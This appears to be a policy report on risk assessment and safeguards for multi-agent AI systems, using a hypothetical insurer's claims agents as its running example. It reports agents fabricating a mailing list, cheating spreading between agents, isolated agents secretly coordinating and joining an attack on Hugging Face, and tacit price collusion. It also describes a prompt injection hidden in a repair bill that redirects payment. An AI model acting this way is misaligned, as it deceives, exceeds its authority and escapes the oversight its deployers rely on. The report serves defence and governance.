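# Regulatory guidance for multi-agent AI systems: risk assessment templates and architectural safeguards

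## Multi-agent AI systems and how they fail

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents whose behaviour depends on one another's messages or actions. Organisations use these systems to divide up work that is too long or too varied for a single agent, in fields such as software development, customer service and insurance. A group can fail even when every agent in it is reliable, because some errors arise from the interactions between agents. Regulators have begun to publish guidance for deployers, the organisations that put agents into use, on how to assess the risks of such a system and which safeguards to build into it.

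### Agents and the links between them

An agent is software in which a language model plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent by this loop.

An agent that assesses insurance claims, for example, starts with a claim and an instruction to work out what the insurer owes. In the planning step, the model writes its next move as text, such as a request to look up the customer's policy. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, turns that text into a database query and runs it. The model receives the policy record as new input, which shows that cover began two days after the accident. The model then plans again and might request proof of the accident's date. A conventional program would handle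 this mismatch only if a programmer had foreseen it. Because the agent can respond to situations nobody foresaw, nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

Two agents form a multi-agent system once one can affect what the other does or the information it has. Direct messages can link them, but so can a shared file or calendar, even if nobody planned the connection. Running copies of the same design count as separate agents because each works from its own context. An agent makes a handoff when it passes work or information to another agent, and it delegates when it gives another agent a task and the authority to carry it out.

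The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes three simple arrangements of agents. In a sequential system, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. For example, a claims-triage agent sends a policy number, an incident date and an amount to an assessment agent. In a supervisor system, one agent coordinates specialised agents and calls on them as needed; the software company ServiceNow sells an orchestrator agent that does this across a customer's departments. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand off to one another when the task requires it. When Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work together on mathematics problems, cheating spread from some agents to others, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

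The way agents are arranged seems to influence how a system fails. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequential pipeline that gave a confident forecast because its later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, agents that critiqued one another's answers suppressed a minority view. These individual cases illustrate the connection but don't show how strong it is.

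At a hypothetical insurer, claims pass through four agents. An intake agent reads the customer's form and documents, an assessment agent decides what the policy covers, a payment agent sends the money, and a checking agent reviews the others' work. Together they handle 2,000 claims in a ten-hour day, or one every 18 seconds, with an average payment of $800, or $1.6 million a day in total.

This design is more ambitious than most of those Reid and colleagues found when they consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups in mid-2026. Deliberate coordination among agents was still rare there, outside coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel. In customer-facing systems with multiple stages, a router agent typically passed a query and its whole context to one specialist, and often only one agent was active at a time. Such a system leaves little room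 for misunderstanding but gives up much of the flexibility that makes agents attractive.

### Who governs the agents

What a deployer can do about a failure depends on who controls the agents at each end of a link. Reid and colleagues therefore sort systems into three governance tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share:

- Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can inspect, restrict or stop any of them.
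- Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under an agreed common framework, as when sellers' pricing agents compete on a marketplace that sets the terms.
- In open environments, an agent meets unknown counterparts and can assume no common framework.

A system can change tier without anyone at the deployer noticing. The insurer controls all four of its agents, so its system looks singular. But if a customer lets a personal AI assistant file a claim, the intake agent exchanges information with an agent the insurer does not govern. Reid and colleagues warn about this misclassification. They place a real claims system, Allianz's Nemo, in the federated tier, among services that customers or their AI browsers may connect to under terms of use.

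### Four families of failure

Miscoordination, the most ordinary of Reid and colleagues' four families of failure, occurs when cooperating agents misread each other or hand work over badly. For example, the insurer's intake agent might pass on a repair bill of $1,150 for a customer who must pay the first $350. If the assessment agent takes the figure as the amount after that deduction, the payment agent sends $1,150 when the insurer owes $800. The intake agent reported the bill correctly, and the assessment agent's reading would have been right if the message had been worded differently. Such misunderstandings are easy to miss in free-form text, so Reid and colleagues favour handoffs with fixed, labelled fields.

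Propagation is the spread of errors, false beliefs, confidential data and malicious instructions between agents. An error that would have stayed within one agent becomes input for the next, often with larger consequences at each step. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a system in which one agent planned, another executed and a third criticised. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

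One agent's false claim can mislead other agents even after people correct it. AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a group chat and files. In mid-2025 the agents were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agent running on OpenAI's o3 model made up a 93-person mailing list and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover its contents, while people in the chat repeatedly told them that there had never been any. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk.

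Much of the harm came from the empty file, because any agent that found it took it as proof that the list was real. The false belief could therefore spread without further messages, and the agents' persistent memory preserved it. Reid and colleagues estimate that the search took more than eight hours of every agent's time. They say a human ended it, whereas AI Digest says the agents eventually gave up on their own. The models came from different companies, but this did not stop the belief from spreading. The models are now old and the stakes were trivial, but a case note in a claims system could mislead agents in the same way if it referred to a document that nobody ever received.

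Strategic failures arise when agents act for parties whose interests diverge. For example, several sellers on a marketplace might each use a pricing agent told to maximise profit. If each agent observes that competitors match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, it stops cutting, and prices settle above the competitive level even though no seller asked for collusion and no agent sent a message. Older pricing software offers a precedent. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted algorithmic pricing.

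Failures of shared infrastructure and environment come from the combined effect of many agents on something they all use. If thousands of shopping agents react to one insurer's small price cut by switching their users to it, the surge may push the price up again, and the agents all move on to the next-cheapest insurer. Each switch makes sense for the individual customer, but together they make the market unstable, and no buyer or seller sees enough of it to know why. This family also includes cases where a counterpart lures an agent away from the governed system, for example onto an outside messaging service where the deployer's safeguards do not apply.

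The terms miscoordination, conflict and collusion come from an earlier report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to cooperate, and conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as can happen in a market. The Gradient Institute's scheme keeps miscoordination and moves conflict and collusion into its strategic family. Its propagation family doesn't match any of the three terms, because a false belief can spread whatever the agents' goals are. The earlier report covers the spread of errors separately, among the conditions that make failure more likely.

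IMDA uses the trio directly, and its example of conflict shows that agents within one organisation can have diverging goals. A customer-support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent in the same company blocks refunds above a threshold. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the Gradient Institute, made the same point. A deployer whose agents all sit in the singular tier would therefore be unwise to skip the strategic family.

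### Why reliable agents can make an unreliable group

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to count such failures. It examines seven popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The conference version draws on more than 1,600 annotated records of runs and distinguishes 14 types of failure. Roughly one failure in three was miscoordination between agents: an agent drifted off the task, withheld information that another needed, failed to ask for clarification, or acted against its own stated reasoning. That figure is now dated, since it describes the systems and models of 2025 and earlier.

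Two studies from late 2026 examine failed runs more closely. Neither updates the one-in-three figure, because each sorts failures differently, but both focus less on how errors begin than on why they go uncorrected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Half the errors entered within the first 18% of the run. In 71 runs the error began in goals, plans or evidence about the task, and in only 11 did it begin in messages, delegation or other coordination between agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

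Those numbers show groups of agents failing to catch each other's mistakes, the one thing several agents might be expected to do well. They also partly support building better individual agents, since fewer initial errors leave less to spread. The findings warrant some caution because a language model, Claude, did the annotation, and most of the runs were attempts at benchmark questions, which are very different from business processes.

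Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 discussions in which groups of agents debated a question over several rounds and got it wrong. Failures to recover from an error appeared in 94.9% of them, and faulty consensus, such as agreement before anyone had checked the evidence, in 83.4% (a discussion could show both). Of 500 discussions that ended in a correct answer, 91.2% also contained an error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. The groups differed in what happened after an error, with a wrong framing of the question persisting in 60% of the failed discussions and 8% of the successful ones.

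Pitre and colleagues also found that increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but giving the agents retrieved evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Their agents ran on freely downloadable models, some very small, and a debate differs from a claims pipeline. Still, if counting reasoning errors cannot distinguish the groups that failed from those that succeeded, a test that only counts each agent's errors cannot either.

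The insurer's checking agent shows how this can mislead a deployer. Suppose the assessment agent gets 1% of claims wrong, or 20 a day, and the checking agent catches 90% of the errors that testers planted in a trial. The deployer would estimate that two wrong claims a day get through. That estimate holds only if the assessment agent's real mistakes are as easy to spot as the planted ones. If both agents run on the same model, the checking agent is likely to be prone to the same mistakes. If it catches only half of them, ten wrong claims a day get through, five times the estimate, with no change in either agent's individual score. Using different models helps only in part. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

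## What regulators have published and what a complete set of guidance contains

By December 2026, a risk manager at the insurer could find official advice on AI agents from Singapore, Australia, the US, the UK and Canada. The EU had passed a binding law, the Artificial Intelligence Act, although its text never mentions agents. Few of these documents cover interactions between agents in detail, and none covers every step from first assessing the claims system to reporting a failure.

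### The main documents

Singapore's framework comes closest to a general manual. IMDA wrote it for organisations that deploy agents they have built or bought, and compliance is voluntary. The framework covers limiting risks before deployment, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls, and preparing end users. Version 1.5, which IMDA published on 20 May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, added a section on systemic and multi-agent risks and made the complexity of the whole system a factor in the risk assessment. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch every workflow at scale, which is a realistic starting point for an insurer that settles a claim every 18 seconds.

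The Australian report goes much deeper into interactions between agents but has less official standing. The government funded and published it, with a disclaimer that it does not commit the government to any course of action. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they identify for policymakers who can act on each risk and describe the gap where nobody can. For example, the insurer can rewrite a confusing handoff between two of its own agents, but it cannot create a public system for verifying the identity of a customer's AI assistant. The report leaves out failures within a single agent, so a deployer needs other guidance for those.

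*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is stricter. Published in May 2026 by these six cyber security agencies, it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests that they consider dropping a low-value process instead of automating it. The insurer's payment agent would not qualify however good its safeguards were, because it sends out $1.6 million a day based on customers' personal documents.

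One scenario in the six-agency guidance shows how an accidental fault can lead to a security breach. Planning, retrieval and execution agents pass work to one another with little validation. A small flaw in the software that coordinates them makes them keep replanning and handing off vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Some steps fail, agents produce made-up output, and the next agents use it as if it were true. In this degraded state, one agent picks a malicious or badly configured outside tool, whose instructions compromise a second agent and expose sensitive data. The scenario is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But most of the steps require no attacker, so a deployer's security and operations teams have good reason to work from the same assessment.

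The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans narrower, more detailed guidance. Its SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and an overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists separate overlays for single agents and for multi-agent systems, but in late October 2026 the project's page offered draft text only for predictive AI. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a September 2026 executive order told US agencies to use for AI.) The overlays are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. When the insurer overpays a customer by $350 because one agent misread another's figure, nobody has stolen, tampered with or blocked anything, so even a finished overlay might miss ordinary miscoordination.

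UK regulators have mostly explained how existing law applies. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the country's competition, financial, information and communications regulators. Its joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), concerns personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. One member, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), followed in late November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms.

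According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company supplied the AI. They have to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls it needs in real time and under stress. Firms should also prepare for customers who send agents to deal with them, such as an assistant that files a claim with an insurer's intake agent. That means working out how to recognise such an agent, what the customer has consented to, and what the agent may do. As Albu describes them, the expectations focus on these interactions with customers' agents rather than on handoffs inside the firm. A senior manager would have to infer the need to check internal handoffs from the general duty to understand the system.

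Canada's national AI safety institute published guidance on containment, which means keeping agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute developed the guidance. The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes a playbook that organisations can adapt to their own level of risk. Kervin (2026) reported on 4 December, in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*, that the recommendations cover how to restrict agents' access and limit the damage when something goes wrong. The Government of Canada's separate *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* is for federal departments and identifies unintended interactions between systems as a new risk.

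| Document | Purpose | Audience | Legal force | Coverage of multi-agent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | General advice on governing agents | Organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary | A section since May 2026 |
| Report by Reid and colleagues | Map of risks, controls and who can act | Deployers, policymakers, researchers | None | Its whole subject |
| Six-agency guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate | Security | Government, critical infrastructure, industry | Advisory | Mainly under "structural risks", one of five categories |
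| NIST's overlay | Detailed security controls | Users of SP 800-53 | Guidelines, still in preparation | A planned overlay of its own |
| DRCF's statement | Explaining how existing law applies | Businesses and the public | No new duties | Personal AI agents |
| FCA's agentic AI page | Supervisory expectations | Financial firms, technology providers, social media platforms | Rests on binding rules | Customers' agents that deal with firms |
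| Canada's containment guidance | Limiting access and damage | Organisations that use agents | Voluntary | Indirect, since containment limits spread |
| EU AI Act | Regulating AI by level of risk | Providers and deployers | Binding | Not mentioned |

### How the EU AI Act applies

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. Both a single agent and a group of agents fit this definition, so it is unclear whether the insurer's four agents are one AI system or four. A provider who assesses them as four separate systems may never examine the handoffs between them.

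Most of the Act's requirements for deployers concern high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Deployers of these systems must monitor how they run, keep their logs for at least six months, and assign competent people to oversee them. Providers, who develop the systems, must manage risks throughout each system's life and design it so that people can oversee it. An organisation that builds a multi-agent system for its own use from a purchased model may be both provider and deployer.

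These duties were originally to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on new dates. These are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A deployer should check the current consolidated text before planning around either date.

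The dates may not matter for the hypothetical insurer, because settling repair claims is not a listed use. Its four agents can pay claims without meeting the high-risk duties that apply to a single model that prices health insurance. The Act classifies systems by their purpose, regardless of how many agents they contain or what authority those agents pass to one another. It also applies its duties to each system separately, so if a customer's assistant and the insurer's intake agent misinterpret each other's messages, both systems may comply while nobody has a duty to assess the exchange between them.

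### The parts of a complete set

The risk manager needs help deciding whether the guidance applies, assessing the system and choosing safeguards, and needs further help after a failure or when the system changes. A complete set of guidance therefore needs a scope with definitions, an assessment template, a catalogue of safeguards, worked cases, an incident form and a revision policy.

A regulator could borrow most of its scope and definitions from Reid and colleagues, whose report has a glossary and the three governance tiers. Their definition of an agent is stricter than some. It excludes software that calls a language model once and then follows a fixed script, because that software never observes a result and plans again. IMDA notes that there is no consensus on what defines an agent, and US agencies now write "SI agents" where others write "AI agents". A regulator has to choose one definition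 and give borderline examples, or two deployers with identical systems will reach different answers about whether the guidance covers them.

Parts of an assessment template have been published, but not a complete one. IMDA tells organisations to consider what actions an agent can take, whether anyone can reverse them and how autonomous the agent is. Version 1.5 added the use of third-party products alongside system complexity. Reid and colleagues add the governance tier. None of the documents seems to contain a form that a deployer fills in for each link between agents, though the insurer's deductible error occurs at such a link. The intake agent and the assessment agent could each pass an individual review without either review covering the ambiguous figure that passes between them.

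Safeguards are much easier to find. The six-agency guidance organizes its advice by stage, from design through development and deployment to operation. Reid and colleagues organize theirs by governance tier and identify who can apply each control. The Canadian guidance adds a playbook for containment. A regulator would help more by choosing among these safeguards, removing duplicates and linking each one to the risks it reduces than by publishing another list.

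Regulators have also published worked cases, though some can teach more than others. IMDA's framework includes contributions from companies such as the bank OCBC and the software firm Workday, and IMDA's own example applies the framework to the open-source agent OpenClaw. Companies have little reason to volunteer cases that embarrass them, whereas a supervisor sees more of the failures. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws examples of both good and poor practice from its supervisory work and from firms that test AI with its help. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026), which reports on these examples, highlights the FCA's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. A complete set of guidance would need at least one case that follows an error from agent to agent, because a deployer who has only read about single agents may not know what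 to look for.

The closest thing to an incident form is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cyber security agency (CISA). It sets out ten voluntary practices, from technical preparation to notifying the government and informing the public. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the three agencies say they may also apply to deployers. The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures.

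That definition fits an agent that escapes its test environment. It would probably miss the insurer's overpayments, since every agent involved works as its operator intended and bypasses no controls. It also excludes actions directed by an attacker, so a malicious instruction that spread from agent to agent would need a different category. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but a long run of $350 errors would hardly count as one. No existing document seems to supply a suitable form for failures that arise between agents that each work as intended.

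The last part is a revision policy. IMDA calls its framework a living document and invites feedback and case studies, and the FCA plans regular updates to its agentic AI page, as Albu reports. Deployers also need to know when a change in the guidance or in their own system invalidates a completed assessment, which these plans don't cover.

### How much legal force to give it

A regulator can publish all of this as voluntary guidance, have supervisors expect it of the firms they oversee, or write it into binding rules. Voluntary guidance is the quickest to publish and correct. IMDA could add a multi-agent section without waiting for a legislature, and companies had an incentive to comment because the result might be useful to them. But the most careless deployers are the least likely to read voluntary guidance. For example, the six agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk tasks, yet the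 FCA observes that financial firms are already moving from experiments to deployment.

Supervisory expectations put more pressure on a firm without requiring a new law. Under the UK's Consumer Duty, a financial firm must avoid causing its customers foreseeable harm. Once a regulator has published a description of how agents mislead one another, a firm will find it harder to argue that such a failure was unforeseeable. The FCA has deliberately chosen to rely on existing frameworks and plans no extra regulations for AI. But this approach needs a supervisor that already has powers over the deployer and enough staff to use those powers. A software company or a warehouse operator could run the same multi-agent system as the insurer without any regulator routinely asking how it works.

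Binding rules apply even to deployers who would rather not take part. But they are slow to write and change, so a rule written for the agents of 2024 might fit those of 2028 badly. Even a finished law can take longer than planned to apply, as happened with the EU's dates for high-risk systems.

The parts of the set don't all need the same legal force. The template and the catalogue will need frequent correction, which favours publishing them as voluntary guidance. Sector supervisors could then accept a completed template as evidence that a firm has met its existing duties, and allow another method if the firm can show that it covers the same points. The case for making incident reporting compulsory is stronger. A firm that reports a failure bears the embarrassment and the cost, while most of the benefit goes to other firms that can avoid the same mistake, so firms are likely to report too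 few failures voluntarily.

Some problems also need a common rule because no deployer can solve them alone. One is giving agents verifiable identities, which would let a firm tell who is acting, for whom and with what authority. The market has begun to set its own standards for this. The Mills Review, which examined the long-term effects of AI on UK retail financial services for the FCA, warns that these standards may not work together, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. If every large platform invented its own standard, the insurer's intake agent might have to support several and would still meet assistants that used none of them.

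### Outcomes or designs

A regulator also has to decide whether to require a particular result or a particular design. The FCA prefers outcomes because they leave firms free to adapt as technology changes. But outcomes are hard to measure in a multi-agent system. Suppose a regulator told the insurer to let through no more than five wrong claims a day. The insurer would report two, its estimate from planted errors, even if shared blind spots had raised the true figure to ten.

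A design rule might not catch this either. If the regulator required a second agent to check every assessment, the insurer could pass the inspection by showing that it has one, while still getting ten claims a day wrong. The rule would also discourage the insurer from replacing that agent with something better, such as ordinary software that compares each payment with the policy's limit.

A workable compromise is for the regulator to state the outcome and prescribe the evidence, for example by requiring the insurer to test its checking agent on real past mistakes. Fixed designs then make sense mainly where an error would be hard to undo or where an inspector needs something simple to verify. A regulator can also prescribe who makes a decision without prescribing the decision itself. Under the six-agency guidance, as reported by the security news site CyberScoop, system designers, not the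 agent, must decide which actions need a person's approval. This lets the insurer set the threshold at $2,000 or $10,000 but prevents the payment agent from choosing it.

### Is it too early?

UK Finance (2025), a banking trade body, argued in November that regulators should not add regulation and guidance on agentic AI prematurely. It wanted them to understand the technology first, with input from industry, and to focus on specific points of genuine uncertainty. It warned that they could otherwise slow down beneficial uses.

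There are good reasons to rely on existing frameworks rather than write separate guidance for multi-agent systems. Reid and colleagues found that few organisations yet run elaborate groups of agents, so such guidance would have few users. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the Mills Review concluded that the UK's current framework is a strong foundation for AI in finance. Even the six cyber agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their established frameworks instead of treating it as a separate discipline. A small firm that already completes risk assessments for data protection, operational resilience and outsourcing could reasonably ask what a fourth would add.

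The same six agencies admit, however, that existing frameworks do not yet cover some of the risks unique to agents, CyberScoop reports. The Mills Review expects several UK regimes to come under increasing pressure as AI begins to act on behalf of firms and consumers, and it recommends a "disciplined and progressive" adaptation. TheCityUK, which represents financial and professional services, told the FCA's review that its members need targeted clarity on how existing rules apply to specific uses of AI, particularly where supply chains are complex and technology providers are unregulated.

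Events since UK Finance wrote have also weakened the case for waiting. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). Mehta (2026) argued in *Out of Bounds* that the incident exposed deep flaws in both AI oversight and the leading laboratories' security. Wright (2026) reported in *Why ‘AI swarms’ have some experts calling for stricter regulation* that, by September, agents that work together were acting outside their instructions more often. In October, an international group of scientists called for better containment (The Canadian Press, *More damaging AI hacking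 incidents to come unless changes are made*, 2026).

The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that isolation can fail when many capable agents work at once. It is much weaker evidence on whether an insurer's assessment agent will misread a repair bill, because a laboratory's evaluation of hacking skills has little in common with claims processing. The attack therefore supports early guidance on containment more directly than it supports a detailed template for business processes.

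The argument that guidance is premature is strongest against binding rules that prescribe a design, because those are hard to withdraw if the technology changes. It is much weaker against a voluntary template, which a regulator can correct within months and which takes a deployer a few days of work. Waiting also has a drawback, because organisations are choosing their architectures now, and separating agents that already share a database and passwords is harder than keeping them apart from the start. Under UK Finance's own test of genuine uncertainty, guidance on how to assess a handoff between two agents would come before guidance on a firm's responsibility for the systems it buys, which the FCA has already made clear.

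## The risk assessment template, field by field

A risk assessment template is a form on which a deployer describes a system, works out how it could fail and names the person who accepts the remaining risk. For a multi-agent system, the form must cover the links between agents as well as the agents themselves, because errors like the insurer's misread deductible arise at a link. The nine fields below draw on the factors IMDA uses to judge whether a task suits an agent and on Reid and colleagues' ten risk factors for systems under singular governance.

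| Field | What the deployer enters | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and accountable person | The task, what an error would cost and whom it would hurt, and one named employee who answers for the whole system | Handoffs need an owner too |
| 2. Inventory of agents | Each agent's model, supplier, tools, data, permissions and freedom to choose its own steps | Shows what each agent could damage |
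| 3. Map of links | Which agents can message, delegate to or create which others, and in what format | Errors and authority travel along links |
| 4. Shared memory and shared models | Files and databases that several agents use, and models they have in common | Agents can mislead each other without a message, or make the same mistake |
| 5. Outside counterparties and governance tier | Any agent that someone else controls, and the lowest tier that applies | Determines which safeguards the deployer can enforce |
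| 6. Risk factors | Present, absent or unknown for each of the ten, with the place where it occurs | Points to the failures that are most likely |
| 7. Safeguards | The measure against each factor, and who maintains it | Exposes factors with no safeguard |
| 8. Residual risk | What could still go wrong, how often, and who accepts it | Makes acceptance a decision by a named person |
| 9. Expiry and reassessment | An end date, and the events that end the assessment sooner | The system will change after approval |

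The template's order roughly follows ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management. As Reid and colleagues explained in their 2025 report, the standard separates identifying what could happen, analysing its likelihood and impact, and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Fields 1 to 6 cover the first step. The second needs a rating method, and field 8 records the decision.

### The purpose and the agents

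The first field names one person because every agent can have an owner while nobody is responsible for the handoffs between them. IMDA describes how PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, divided responsibility for three agents that draft sections of internal reports. The use case owner is accountable for the whole application. A risk team advises on controls, a development team builds and monitors the system, and the staff who use the drafts review them. At the insurer, the head of claims could be the owner.

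The inventory then collects most of what IMDA's factors require. Five factors affect how much harm a failure would do:

- how much error the task tolerates
- whether the agent can see sensitive data
- whether it can reach external systems
- how much it can change
- whether anyone can reverse its actions

Another five affect how likely a failure is:

- how freely the agent chooses its own steps
- how complex the task is
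- how exposed the agent is to external systems
- whether an outside company supplies or operates it
- how complex the whole system is

External access appears in both lists because an agent that can send data out may leak it, and an agent that reads the web may take in malicious instructions.

A deployer can answer nine of these ten questions by looking at one agent at a time, which is convenient but can be misleading. The insurer's intake agent reads documents from strangers, so it is exposed to manipulation, but it cannot spend money. The payment agent can spend $1.6 million a day but reads only internal files. Neither agent combines high exposure with high impact, so two separate reviews might approve both. Yet the payment agent acts on files that the intake agent helped to write. Only the tenth question, about the complexity of the whole system, would lead the deployer to look for this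 combination, and it is worded very generally.

The inventory also has to cover short-lived agents. Some agents can create others to handle part of a task, and these may be gone before anyone lists them. The practical solution is to record which agents can create others and what they may pass on to them. If a supplier will not say which model an agent runs on, the right entry is "unknown", because a guess would hide a gap that matters in field 4.

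### The ten risk factors

Reid and colleagues chose the ten factors with the strongest evidence for in-house systems. A system can have several of these factors and still work well, so the presence of one is not in itself a reason to reject the system. The last column below gives a judgement on whether someone reviewing a single agent would notice the factor.

| Risk factor | What it means | Failures it enables | Visible in one agent? |
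|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-language handoffs | Agents pass each other free-form text | Misunderstandings, spreading errors, leaks of confidential data | No |
| Task verification gap | No agent compares the system's result with the original task | Spreading errors, gradual drift away from the facts | No |
| Model monoculture | Agents share a model, training background or prompt | Spreading errors, false consensus | No |
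| Conformity bias | Agents defer to an apparent consensus instead of checking | False consensus, spreading errors | Partly |
| Single-user training | Models learn to serve one user and struggle to keep several people's information apart | Leaks of one person's data to another | Yes |
| Specification-execution gap | An agent interprets an instruction differently from its author | Actions outside the agent's authority, miscoordination | Yes |
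| Inter-agent delegation | Agents can ask, authorise or create other agents to act for them | Use of another agent's authority, created agents that run unsupervised | No |
| Distributed multi-agent state | No single record holds everything behind a decision | Nobody can find the cause of a failure or follow the reasoning | No |
| Throughput beyond human review | Agents act faster than people can check | Reviewers approve actions without real scrutiny | Partly |
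| Emergent behaviour | Interactions produce behaviour that no agent shows alone | The system fails although every agent passed its own test | No |

An assessment of single agents would miss six of the ten. If four reviewers each assessed one of the insurer's agents, they could all record the model correctly, and none would notice that the four agents use the same one. A review of the payment agent would show that it may send money, but not which other agents can ask it to. When an agent without permission for an action gets an agent with permission to do it, security engineers call the failure a confused deputy. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this because they are rarely trained to question whether an instruction is authorised.

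Two more factors would show up only partly in tests of a single agent. A tester can measure how readily one agent gives in to a majority, but the harm depends on which other agents it hears from. A person who can properly review 100 decisions a day from one agent cannot review 400 from four agents, even though each agent's volume looks manageable.

The remaining two are visible in a single agent and can be serious there. Reid and colleagues cite work by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which agents summarising meetings between several people leaked private information about 40% of the time, even with explicit privacy instructions. Links between agents then spread the leaked information further, because the next agent cannot tell what the first should have left out.

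The answer to field 6 should state where each factor occurs, because a yes or no would be useless for some factors. The specification-execution gap, for example, is present in every system, since every agent interprets its instructions as it works. The head of claims would learn very little from the answer "present". A more useful answer is "the intake agent states the repair cost in a sentence, without saying whether it includes the deductible", which identifies something to fix.

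The list also needs a line for conflicting goals. Reid and colleagues include this factor only from the federated tier upwards, so a deployer who used only the ten items could overlook a conflict like the one over refunds in IMDA's example.

### Finding the links that matter

A deployer can start the map in field 3 from the system's design documents, but these show only the planned links, and permissions and shared files often allow others. Four agents have 12 possible one-way links and ten agents have 90, so the deployer needs a way to find the dangerous ones. Threat modelling and taint tracing are two ways to do this, with different starting points.

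In threat modelling, the team chooses something an attacker would want, such as a payment to the wrong account, and lists the places where an attacker could get in. It then writes out the steps from each entry point to that goal and asks what would stop each step. IMDA recommends the method because it produces specific sequences of events, which lead to better-targeted safeguards. Common threats to agents include memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's stored data, and tool misuse, in which an attacker tricks an agent into using a legitimate tool harmfully. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, offers a reference threat model for agents, with worked examples.

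To trace taint, the team marks as tainted every input that an outsider could have written, then follows it through the system. If an agent reads tainted data, its output becomes tainted, and so does any file that stores the output. The taint ends only where something reliable checks the data, such as ordinary software that compares a bank account number with the one on the customer's policy.

Suppose a customer of the insurer uploads a repair bill with hidden text claiming that the garage has changed its bank account. The intake agent copies the new account number into the case notes. On the designers' diagram, the notes go to the assessment agent, which ignores bank details because it only decides what the policy covers. But the payment agent reads the same notes to find out where to send the money. The trace therefore shows a route from the uploaded document to the insurer's bank account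 that bypasses the assessment agent, so the map needs an added arrow from intake to payment.

The same exercise can catch honest mistakes if the team also treats unchecked data as tainted. The $1,150 repair bill was genuine, but no reliable check established whether the figure included the deductible. Tracing the figure to the payment agent would have shown that no step compared it with the policy.

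Taint tracing is less useful with language models because an agent mixes everything it reads, so after a few handoffs almost all the data in a system may count as tainted. In that case, the team learns most by working back from the actions that are hardest to undo and finding the last reliable check before each one.

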